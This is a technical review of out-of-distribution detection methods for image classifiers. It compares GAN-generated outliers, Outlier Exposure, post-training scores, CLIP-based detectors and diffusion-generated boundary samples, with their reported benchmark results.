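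Huang and colleagues also tested several losses on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image. With the penalty on real images only, training diverged. With penalties on both real and generated images, training with the classic GAN loss was stable, but the generator produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds. With the new loss, it produced all of them. The joint confidence loss contains no such penalty. A generator that misses part of the data would probably also leave part of the edge without outliers.

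This means a second run could end with a rather different generator. It doesn't invalidate the detection results, since Lee and colleagues trained for a fixed 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured the result.

### Results with generated outliers

In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues again used VGGNet as the classifier, and they used DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN for images, as the generator and discriminator. The detection score was still plain confidence. The table gives the true negative rate in percent at their usual threshold. The last column shows results with an added pull-away term, which encourages variety among the generated images.

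| Training data | Test outliers | Cross-entropy | Real outliers | Joint confidence loss | Joint loss with pull-away term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | used in training | 90.1 | 92.3 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | used in training | 25.4 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 | 44.8 |
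| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 | 49.1 |

The joint loss beat cross-entropy on all six pairs. Accuracy rose from 80.14% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10 and barely changed on SVHN, going from 93.82% to 93.81%.

The method nearly solved the problem as posed on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it more than doubled the detection rate for photographs but still missed 61% of the LSUN scenes and 75% of the house numbers. The cross-entropy network's AUROC against LSUN was 40.7, worse than random guessing, and the joint loss raised it to 75.1. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of 95 for plain confidence on CIFAR-10, though with a different network and a different collection of scenes. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to an unusually poor baseline.

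Lee and colleagues call it "quite remarkable" that generated outliers outperformed real ones on collections not used in training, but this was true only for CIFAR-10. The real outliers there were house numbers, a poor choice for learning to detect other photographs. For SVHN, the real outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, which had already given 100% on both unseen collections, and generated outliers did slightly worse.

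#### An ordinary GAN as the source

Lee and colleagues also trained the classifier on samples from an ordinary GAN that they had fitted to the data beforehand. This often improved detection over cross-entropy, but the joint loss did better in every case. Training on samples from a perfect GAN would only have smoothed the labels. They attribute the improvement to real GANs imitating the data imperfectly and so producing a few boundary samples by accident, which fits what Dai and colleagues saw on SVHN.

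The KL term in the generator's objective may not explain the joint loss's advantage, because the comparison also changed when the generator was trained. The ordinary GAN had finished training before the classifier started, whereas the joint generator changed throughout. Its early, crude images may have given the classifier a wider range of outliers than a finished GAN could. Lee and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training an ordinary GAN alongside the classifier, with the KL term removed from step 2 only, but they do not report that experiment.

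#### ODIN

The joint loss changes how the classifier is trained but not which detector is used, so it can be combined with ODIN. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class, then uses the resulting confidence as its score. Lee and colleagues found that the jointly trained classifier with plain confidence typically outperformed the cross-entropy classifier with ODIN, and that adding ODIN to the jointly trained classifier improved detection further. This supports their argument that a detector's success depends on how the classifier was trained.

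#### The pull-away term

Outliers occupy a much larger space than the data, so a good outlier generator should produce varied samples. A GAN provides no formula for its own density, which makes its variety hard to measure directly. Lee and colleagues used the pull-away term as a substitute. For a batch of M generated images it is

(1 / (M(M − 1))) · Σ cos²(G(z_i), G(z_j)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, treated as lists of pixel values. The term equals 1 when all the images are identical and 0 when they are all at right angles. Dai and colleagues had applied it to a network's internal features instead of pixels, and it cut their error rate on SVHN from 6.83% to 4.63%.

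The term had a mixed effect in the joint loss. With CIFAR-10, it added about ten points to the true negative rate for both photograph collections but cut the rate for house numbers from 25.4% to 13.2%, slightly below the rate with plain cross-entropy. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 66.8 to 69.5, so the overall ranking improved even though performance at the chosen threshold got worse. Lee and colleagues judged the gains "relatively marginal (or controversial)" and left the term as an option, citing the extra complexity of training.

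### How Lee and colleagues chose their settings

The joint loss uses no real outliers for training, but Lee and colleagues tuned it the same way as the confidence loss with real outliers. They minimised detection error on 1,000 images from each test outlier collection and reported the best test result.

The search covered 21 values of β from 0 to 2, two batch sizes and three learning rates, or 126 combinations. Plain cross-entropy has no β, so it had only six combinations. Picking the best of more candidates favours the joint loss, though this alone is unlikely to have lifted the SVHN results from below 50% to 99%. It matters more for smaller differences, such as the rise from 13.7% to 25.4% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

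β was probably not tuned separately for each outlier collection. The options included β = 0, so separate tuning would have let the confidence loss with real outliers roughly match the cross-entropy result on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, but it did worse. Even tuning one β per classifier gives an advantage that a deployed system would lack, because its operators don't have 1,000 examples of the outliers it will encounter. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects to tuning on outliers in general, because they are hard to define in advance and the choice of them can easily bias learning. Later comparisons tested the joint loss without such tuning.

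## Using real outliers, or none

Training a GAN alongside the classifier adds computation and makes training less stable. Two groups of researchers argue that a detector doesn't need a GAN. One keeps the uniform target but takes its outliers from existing image or text datasets. The other trains the classifier normally and looks for a better detection score to compute afterwards.

### Outlier Exposure

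Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on a large, varied set of real outliers, a method they called Outlier Exposure. For classifiers, they used the cross-entropy form of Lee and colleagues' confidence loss. For small images, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of photographs scraped from the web, and removed every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For larger photographs, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and for text, they used sentences from Wikipedia.

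In most of the image experiments they trained a classifier normally and then fine-tuned it for ten epochs, with a weight of 0.5 on the outliers. They chose that weight using noise and damaged training images, such as pictures cut into 16 patches that were then shuffled. This was stricter than what Lee and colleagues did, which was to tune on images from the test collections.

The table gives each classifier's averages over all the test outliers, with confidence as the score. FPR95 here is the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of outliers.

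| Training data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The method also worked on text. The average AUROC for a classifier of newsgroup posts rose from 82.7 to 97.7. Hendrycks and colleagues also report that calibration improved, and that detection was weaker when they gave the network a reject class.

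Fine-tuning with the outliers barely reduced accuracy, raising the CIFAR-10 error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%. Including them from the start of training instead lowered the error rate to 4.26%, with a false alarm rate of 6.15%. The researchers preferred fine-tuning because it took less time and memory.

Outliers similar to the training data remained hard to detect. With CIFAR-100 images as test outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier's false alarm rate fell from 43.5% to 28.0%, still the highest for any of its eight test collections. When the CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on CIFAR-10 images, the rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%, and the AUROC rose only from 75.4 to 75.7. A scene classifier tested on 69 unfamiliar kinds of scene had a false alarm rate of about 87% with or without the extra training.

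For a network trained this way, the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction is a better score than confidence because it takes every class into account. With 200 classes, a prediction can have a low maximum probability and still rule out most of the classes, which a uniform prediction would not do. Using the cross-entropy as the score cut the Tiny ImageNet classifier's average false alarm rate from 14.0% to 7.5%.

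### Re-running the joint confidence loss

To compare generated outliers with real ones, Hendrycks and colleagues re-ran the public code of Lee and colleagues with its default settings. They used a Wide ResNet, a stronger network than VGGNet, and tested one model on all the outlier collections, whereas they understood Lee and colleagues to have trained and tuned a new network for each. Whether or not this was so, the re-run removed any advantage from tuning on the test outliers. They then fine-tuned the GAN-trained network on real outliers.

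| Training data | Measure | Cross-entropy | With GAN | With GAN, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

The GAN raised the AUROC by about two points on each dataset but increased the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10. One measure can improve while the other worsens because AUROC covers all thresholds, whereas the false alarm rate here (FPR95) is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers. That threshold has to be above the classifier's confidence on nearly all of them, so it depends on the outliers that the classifier is most confident about.

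These gains are far smaller than those Lee and colleagues reported, probably in part because the plain network here was much stronger than theirs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GAN. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen their outlier weight on validation data, while the GAN ran with default settings from code written for other networks. Tuning it on the same validation data might have helped. The last column also doesn't isolate the effect of real outliers, because those networks were first trained on generated outliers. Still, these results give no evidence that generated samples helped once real ones were available. The earlier CIFAR-10 network, a narrower Wide ResNet trained without GAN samples, did slightly better, with a false alarm rate of 9.5% and an AUROC of 97.8. On CIFAR-100 the gap was wider, with an AUROC of 87.9 without the GAN and 77.9 with it.

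### Which outliers help

Lee and colleagues had argued that the most useful outliers lie close to the data. Hendrycks and colleagues found that variety matters too. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). AUPR depends on how rare outliers are, and with one outlier for every five in-distribution images in their tests, random guessing would score about 17. Training without outliers had given 59.2. The score rose to 78.5 with 10 outlier classes and 85.1 with 30, but only to 85.3 with 50.

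CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so adding classes probably also added images. Two other results help separate the effects of variety and quantity. Using all of CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier barely helped, although it supplied 50,000 images in ten classes. By contrast, 50,000 images drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the full collection.

They also tested whether difficult outliers are enough, by giving more weight to those the network handled worst. Detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on noise and other images without realistic local detail. This counts against the idea that a classifier trained at the edge of the data will handle everything farther out, though the difficult outliers were photographs rather than generated samples.

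For text, detection did depend on how closely the outliers resembled the training data. Unprocessed Wikipedia sentences differed from the training text in superficial ways, and a network could achieve a low loss by relying on these differences. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers had failed in much the same way. Making the Wikipedia sentences look more like the training text improved detection significantly.

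The number of outliers a detector needs depends on the task. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) studied anomaly detection, in which the detector has to recognise normal data but not sort it into classes. In their main test, one ImageNet class was normal and images from other classes were anomalies. A standard two-class network trained to separate the normal class from only 256 random photographs outperformed the best previous methods. Training with a single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 79.3.

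However, 256 outliers may not be enough for a ten-class classifier. When Liznerski and colleagues combined many classes into one varied normal class, which is closer to the problem of Lee and colleagues, they needed more outliers for the best performance. Random photographs were also not very informative as outliers for detecting defects in manufactured parts. With fewer than 32 outliers, a network trained to gather normal images around a central point did better than a standard two-class network. The first network marks off a limited region as normal, whereas the two-class network divides the space in two and may leave large unfamiliar areas on the normal side.

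### Objections to relying on real outliers

Suitable outliers may not exist. *BootOOD* (2025) points out that even a carefully chosen collection may not match the fine distinctions in a specialised task. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns that a detector can become biased towards the kinds of outlier in its training data. The weak results on near outliers support this concern. A hospital that wants to detect a new disease cannot collect images of it in advance, and unrelated photographs are a poor substitute.

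Training outliers may also overlap too much with the test outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of detection methods, that both CIFAR datasets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the exact CIFAR images, but probably left many other pictures of the same kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues therefore require training and test outliers to have different classes. They admit that the first version of their benchmark broke this rule, which partly turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

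The leftover pictures can also show the classifier's own classes, such as cats, and the loss then trains it to give uniform predictions on them. The formula for the best possible prediction suggests that a small share of such images does limited harm. If one outlier in ten actually comes from the same distribution as the training data and β = 0.5, a ten-class classifier's optimal confidence on a clear training image is still about 0.96. If half the outliers come from that distribution, the optimal confidence falls to 0.82.

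If the outliers come from a different dataset, the classifier may learn how the datasets differ in cropping or image quality rather than in content. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) raises this problem and favours a benchmark that mixes in-distribution images into the unlabelled outliers, so that a model has to learn differences in content.

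The main image collection behind the original results was 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew in 2020 because it contained derogatory labels and offensive pictures. For its CIFAR tests, the current version of OpenOOD instead uses 597 ImageNet classes that don't overlap with the training data or the test outliers.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with these 597 classes as outliers. Detection improved for most new kinds of object but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. The network also became over 10% less accurate on altered images of its own classes, such as pictures in an unfamiliar style. Many applications need the classifier to recognise altered images, such as a blurred photo of a dog.

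Li and colleagues found significantly lower accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images as well. Using the same dataset, outliers and type of network, Zhang and colleagues measured a much smaller drop, from 95.1% to 94.6%. The size of the drop therefore seems to depend on details of training.

### Scores computed after training

The other alternative to generating samples is to keep an ordinary classifier and extract more information from it, as ODIN does. This requires no outliers for training and leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, by the same four researchers who introduced the joint confidence loss, proposed another such method later in 2018.

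Their method uses the features the network computes just before its logits. It records the mean feature vector of each class and how the features vary around those means, and scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean. This distance measures each difference relative to the usual spread in that direction, so a difference of 5 counts much more for a feature with a standard deviation of 1 than for one with a standard deviation of 10.

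The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), needs only the logits. With the sign chosen so that higher values indicate in-distribution data, it is

E(x) = ln Σ exp(z_k),

where z_k is the logit of class k. This is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. The logits 2, 1 and 0 and the logits −8, −9 and −10, which give the same confidence, have energy scores of 2.41 and −7.59, so a threshold at zero would separate the two inputs.

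Inputs with the same energy score can differ in confidence. Three equal logits of 1.31 give a uniform prediction, but their energy score is 2.41, the same as for the fairly clear cat with logits 2, 1 and 0. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of evidence level and sharpness. Level is how strongly an input matches the classes in absolute terms, and sharpness is how far the best match stands out from the rest. Energy depends mostly on level, which softmax confidence discards.

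Ordinary training doesn't directly set the overall level of the logits, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. An energy detector relies on the network happening to produce larger logits for familiar inputs. The uniform target doesn't set the level either. An outlier with logits 5, 5 and 5 meets this target, yet its energy score is 6.10, well above the cat's 2.41. Training with a uniform target therefore suits scores that depend on how even the prediction is, and its effect on energy is harder to predict.

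Li and colleagues argue that no score can make up for information the classifier never learned. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The network produced nearly the same features for cats and dogs because training never required it to tell them apart, and the Mahalanobis AUROC was only 53.7. A second network, trained on cars and trucks, confidently classified dogs as trucks. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three outlier collections, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the outliers.

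This objection is strongest for classifiers with few classes, because a network that has to distinguish a thousand kinds of object learns many more features. Li and colleagues agree that larger models and more varied pretraining help. On their harder ImageNet test, however, any detector using the features of even the largest network would still have more than 5% error.

### Comparing the two approaches

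Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods under the same rules, tuning them on separate validation data. Their main results include Outlier Exposure but not the joint confidence loss. The table gives AUROC for near and far outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
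| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 91.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 | 61.9 | 74.7 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

Outlier Exposure clearly beat these four scores on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it gained eight points over the baseline on near outliers, but this gain is less general than it looks. The near group consists of Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the training outliers came from other ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test outliers resemble it. In the original experiments, Outlier Exposure barely changed the AUROC of CIFAR-100 classifiers against CIFAR-10. If the same was true here, nearly all the gain came from Tiny ImageNet.

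On far outliers for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the extra training made detection slightly worse than the baseline. ASH, a post-training method that removes most of the network's weaker activations before computing a score, reached 93.9 on the same outliers. It did poorly on CIFAR-10, scoring 75.3 on near outliers and 78.5 on far ones. No method was best in every test, but methods that changed the training tended to do well on small datasets, while post-training scores did better on the full ImageNet with its 1,000 classes.

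Zhang and colleagues left Outlier Exposure out of the full ImageNet comparison because they could not easily find outliers separate from the test images. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) has since compared eight methods of this family with a range of post-training scores on CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet. Its CIFAR-10 tests still include a resized version of LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues exclude because obvious artefacts make the images easy to detect.

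Other recent work keeps real outliers but changes the target. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, object that a uniform target gives "truck" and "cat" the same probability for an image of a school bus. Their target is the network's own prediction, softened by a learned temperature. At a temperature of 4, for example, a prediction of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 becomes a target of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. They report a lower FPR95 than Outlier Exposure in every setting. The reduction was 0.6 points on near outliers and 9.1 on far ones for CIFAR-100, and between 2.0 and 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200.

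The theory behind their method is less convincing. Wan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between average scores for in-distribution data and outliers, but a method with a lower upper limit does not necessarily have a smaller gap. For inputs whose labels are certain, a flexible enough classifier trained on the uniform target already ranks the training outliers as well as possible, so any advantage of a softer target must come from how real networks learn and generalise.

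### Pretrained vision-language models

Models trained on images and text together can be used to detect outliers without training a classifier. The best known is CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with the written names of the classes and picking the closest. MCM applies the maximum-softmax baseline to CLIP, using the similarities between the image and the class names in place of logits.

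NegLabel improves on this by adding thousands of words unrelated to the classes. Its score is the share of the softmax total that falls on the real class names, so a photograph of a ship scores low if it matches "harbour" better than "cat", "dog" or "horse". The extra words serve much the same purpose as outlier images in training, but require only a written list.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, compared such methods with trained ones on OpenOOD's full ImageNet test. On near outliers, MCM had an AUROC of 60.1, NegLabel 75.2 and their own method, InterNeg, 82.2, the same as ASH on a classifier trained with data augmentation. On far outliers, InterNeg reached 96.7 and ASH 96.1. They describe InterNeg as needing no training, and its weights are not trained, but it uses 16 labelled images per class (16,000 in all) to choose its words and adds further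 negative examples from the test images as they arrive.

ImageNet is a favourable test for CLIP. *COOkeD* (2025) argues that researchers usually evaluate these detectors within CLIP's "comfort zone", and that training on the task's own data often remains necessary outside it. De la Jara and colleagues provide strong evidence for the first claim. They tested seven detectors on 17 datasets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, and found that each detector accepted more than 80% of outliers on at least one dataset. The share of outliers NegLabel accepted was 13.1 percentage points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38.4 points higher on MNIST. NegLabel had picked almost the same words for both datasets, and these words were barely relevant to handwritten digits.

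Using CLIP also raises the question of overlap again, because a model trained on 400 million captioned images has probably seen many objects that a benchmark counts as unfamiliar. Liznerski and colleagues, who obtained excellent results from CLIP without further training, raise this concern. They cite a check by CLIP's developers, who removed overlapping images and found only an insignificant average drop in performance. But that check covered only copies of test images, and CLIP would still recognize objects such as ships from other training images.

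De la Jara and colleagues found that MCM performs close to chance on satellite images and line drawings, which differ greatly from the photographs and captions CLIP was trained on. Random photographs are also unlikely to make good training outliers for these images. In such fields, generating outliers from the task's own data may still be the most practical option, and researchers now do this with diffusion models as well as GANs.

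## Better ways to generate boundary samples

Several groups agreed with Lee et al. that a classifier should be trained on artificial outliers close to its data, but thought Lee et al.'s GAN was the wrong way to make them. They tried a GAN with different training objectives, then distorted training images, then points in a network's feature space, and most recently images from large image generators.

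### Gaps in the GAN's coverage

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that Lee and colleagues had tested their generator on Gaussian clusters only with a classifier that had already been trained to recognize the edge of the data. In real use, the nearby outliers needed for that training are not available, and the generator is meant to supply them.

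They repeated the experiment without this head start, training the GAN and the classifier together on two round clusters in the plane. Even after much tuning, the generator left parts of the edge empty, and its samples lacked variety. They later found similar gaps with data on a sphere in three dimensions, and they expect the problem to be worse for images, which have far more dimensions.

Vernekar and colleagues suspect that the loss causes the gaps, because nothing in it forces the samples to follow the whole edge. This is true of the KL term, which a single point with a uniform prediction satisfies as well as a full ring does. But the GAN term should penalise a generator for putting all its samples in one place, where a good discriminator would easily recognise them. For Gaussian clusters, the ideal generator derived earlier covers the entire edge. The gaps therefore probably come at least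 partly from the difficulty of training GANs.

### ConfGAN

In *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, Sricharan and Srivastava kept the GAN but reversed the generator's goals. The original method trains the generator to produce samples that are near the data and that the classifier is unsure about. Their ConfGAN generates samples that are away from the data but that the classifier labels confidently, then trains the classifier to give uniform predictions on them. The KL term therefore no longer steers the generator away from the samples the classifier would learn most from.

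ConfGAN's generator tries to raise the average of

β · KL(P ‖ U) + ln(1 − D(x))

over its samples x, while the classifier tries to lower KL(U ‖ P) on the same samples. Sricharan and Srivastava put U first for the classifier because that order gives stronger gradients. Putting P first for the generator has a different advantage. That divergence has an upper limit, so the generator can't raise its objective endlessly by driving one class's probability towards zero.

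The generator and discriminator are now both trained to raise ln(1 − D(x)) on generated samples, instead of competing over it. Any sample that is clearly unlike the data satisfies this term, however far from the data it is. ConfGAN is therefore no longer designed to sample at the edge. It doesn't guarantee coverage either, although the training objective favors moving the generator's samples elsewhere once the classifier's predictions in one region have been corrected.

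On EMNIST characters, the original GAN produced what looked like complete characters, while ConfGAN produced fragments of them. With clothing images from Fashion-MNIST as test outliers, ConfGAN did nearly as well as a classifier trained on those outliers. On colour photographs, its AUROC was about 12% higher on average than the original GAN's. These results come from a short workshop paper and measure detection, not how much of the outlier space the samples cover.

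### Distorting images on and off the data manifold

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) dropped the GAN. They assumed that the images of each class lie on a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. An outlier near the data can then lie just off this surface, or on it but outside the region the data occupies.

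They found both with a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. For MNIST, their encoder compressed each image's 784 pixel values into eight numbers.

- **Off the surface.** Calculate how the rebuilt image changes when each of the eight numbers changes slightly. This gives eight directions along the surface. Then shift the original image a short random distance in a direction perpendicular to all eight.
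- **On the surface.** Fit a Gaussian distribution to the compressed training images, and find the ellipsoid around its mean that contains 95% of them. Then pick random points on the ellipsoid and decode them into images.

The off-surface shifts mostly altered background pixels, while the on-surface samples altered the object itself. Because each off-surface sample starts from a real training image, the method can't collapse onto a few outputs as a GAN can. But every MNIST image has 776 directions perpendicular to the surface, far too many to sample thoroughly. Vernekar and colleagues say full coverage would take a lot of computation, but they found that a few samples were enough for good detection.

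They trained the classifier to put these outliers in a reject class. The table gives FPR95, which in this section is the percentage of outliers accepted.

| Training data | Test outliers | Plain confidence | Joint confidence loss | Autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 23.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5 | 87.4 | 4.1 |
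| Fashion-MNIST classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST classes 5–9 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 19.7 |

The improvement is large in three of the four rows, but on unfamiliar digits the new method did slightly worse than a plain classifier. The comparison changes both the outliers and the training target, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better samples. For Fashion-MNIST, the researchers chose their settings using EMNIST characters, which resemble MNIST digits, and this may have improved the result in the third row. They tested only small greyscale images.

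### Sampling in feature space

Instead of making better images, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, stopped making images altogether. They argued that pixel space has too many dimensions for a generator to train easily. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) creates outliers among the features that a classifier computes just before its logits, typically a few hundred numbers per image. It works as follows during training:

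1. Calculate the mean feature vector of each class, and one covariance matrix for all classes together.
2. Treat each class as a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, draw 10,000 random points from it, and keep the least likely.
3. Pass these points through the classifier's last layer to get their logits, and compute an energy score from the logits.
4. Train a small additional network to tell the energy scores of real training data from those of the virtual outliers. Its output later serves as the detection score.

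VOS therefore replaces the uniform target as well as the GAN. Its outliers lie quite close to the data. With 512 features, even the least likely of 10,000 points is only about 12% farther in Mahalanobis distance from the class mean than a typical one. However, virtual outliers enter the network after the features are computed, so they don't directly train the earlier layers. If a network gives dogs and cats nearly the same features, as in the experiment of Li and colleagues, no virtual outlier placed around the cats will separate them.

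Du, Wang and colleagues compared VOS with the GAN of Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10, averaging over six outlier collections. With a Wide ResNet, FPR95 was 51.1% for plain confidence, 37.3% for the GAN and 24.9% for VOS. With a DenseNet, the figures were 48.7%, 83.7% and 22.5%. The GAN improved outlier detection with the Wide ResNet but made it much worse with the DenseNet, which supports their description of it as unstable.

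They also tried several kinds of outlier with an object detector. Gaussian noise in feature space gave an AUROC of 86.0, better than the GAN's 83.7 and not far below VOS's 88.7. Outlier Exposure reached 90.2.

#### NPOS

Real features may not follow a Gaussian distribution, so *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses distances between training examples instead. It measures how far each training feature vector is from its k-th nearest neighbour, with k between 100 and 500. A large distance suggests that the example lies at the edge of the data. NPOS adds random noise to such examples several times and keeps the result farthest from its neighbours. *OVOR* (2024) points out that some NPOS samples still fall among the training examples.

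To isolate the effect of sampling, Tao and colleagues trained VOS with the same classification loss as NPOS. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FPR95 was 15.1% with VOS's Gaussian sampling and 5.8% with NPOS. The improvement was much smaller on the full ImageNet, where FPR95 fell from 41.3% to 37.9% and AUROC was 91.2 for both.

These experiments fine-tuned CLIP instead of training a network from scratch. In a later comparison that trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100 alone, NPOS had an FPR95 of 44.0%, compared with 5.8% with CLIP. The networks also differ, but most of the gap is probably due to CLIP's pretraining.

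### Generating outliers with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from written descriptions. Stable Diffusion first converts the description into lists of numbers called embeddings, so the researchers could specify an outlier with embeddings instead of words.

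Their method, Dream-OOD, first trains an encoder that gives each photograph an embedding close to that of its class name. It then uses the NPOS procedure to find embeddings at the sparse edge of the training data. Finally, it substitutes each of these for the class name's embedding in the prompt, and Stable Diffusion generates an image. An embedding at the edge of the "jellyfish" class, for example, produces an image that resembles a jellyfish but is not quite one. Moderate noise worked best, and too much produced images so different from the data that they no longer helped. This supports Lee and colleagues' view that outliers close to the data are more useful.

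How much does the careful choice of embedding matter? For a CIFAR-100 classifier, plain confidence had an average FPR95 of 80.2%, and Dream-OOD reduced it to 40.3%. Simpler ways of obtaining pictures from Stable Diffusion achieved most of this reduction:

| Source of the generated outliers | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Names of 900 other ImageNet classes | 49.9 |
| Class-name embeddings with trained noise | 48.1 |
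| Class-name embeddings with random noise | 45.3 |
| Halfway between two class names | 43.4 |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3 |

Sampling at the edge worked best, but it beat images of unrelated classes by less than ten points. The other thirty points of improvement came with any of these images and the new training loss. That loss uses the energy score, as the VOS loss does.

### BOOD

In *BOOD* (boundary-based out-of-distribution data generation), Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the encoder and Stable Diffusion but changed the method for choosing embeddings. They objected that the sparse regions used in Dream-OOD have no definite relationship to the boundaries between classes, so they searched for those boundaries directly.

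1. **Train the encoder.** As in Dream-OOD, each photograph gets an embedding close to that of its class name. Comparing an embedding with all the class names then gives a simple classifier.
2. **Measure the distance to the boundary.** For each training photograph, calculate which way to change every number in its embedding to raise the classification loss, and move each number by 0.015 in that direction. Repeat until the predicted class changes, for at most 100 steps. The number of steps is the estimated distance.
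3. **Select the nearest examples.** Keep the 5% of embeddings that needed the fewest steps. One that changes class after three steps is a better candidate than one that needs forty.
4. **Cross the boundary.** Move each selected embedding until its class changes, then take two more steps in the same way. Taking too few leaves it close to its original class, and taking too many can carry it well into another.
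5. **Draw the outliers.** Put the new embeddings into Stable Diffusion's prompts and generate 1,000 pictures per class, or 100,000 in all.
6. **Train the detector.** Train a new classifier with cross-entropy on the real photographs, plus a loss that separates their energy scores from those of the generated pictures.

The update in step 2 is a standard adversarial attack, a technique for finding small changes that make a classifier err, but it changes embeddings rather than pixels. The whole procedure took about 17 hours on CIFAR-100, only slightly longer than Dream-OOD, and 7.5 of those hours were spent generating the images.

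#### The reported results

Liao and colleagues report these averages over five outlier collections for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet-100. Accuracy is on the classifier's own test images.

| Method | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ImageNet-100: FPR95 | ImageNet-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 80.15 | 79.04 | 48.08 | 87.64 |
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | 87.36 | 70.12 | 85.42 | 79.52 |
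| VOS | 73.98 | 78.56 | 49.02 | 87.50 |
| NPOS | 46.68 | 78.23 | 44.00 | 85.37 |
| Dream-OOD | 40.31 | 78.94 | 38.76 | 87.54 |
| BOOD | 10.67 | 78.03 | 35.37 | 87.92 |

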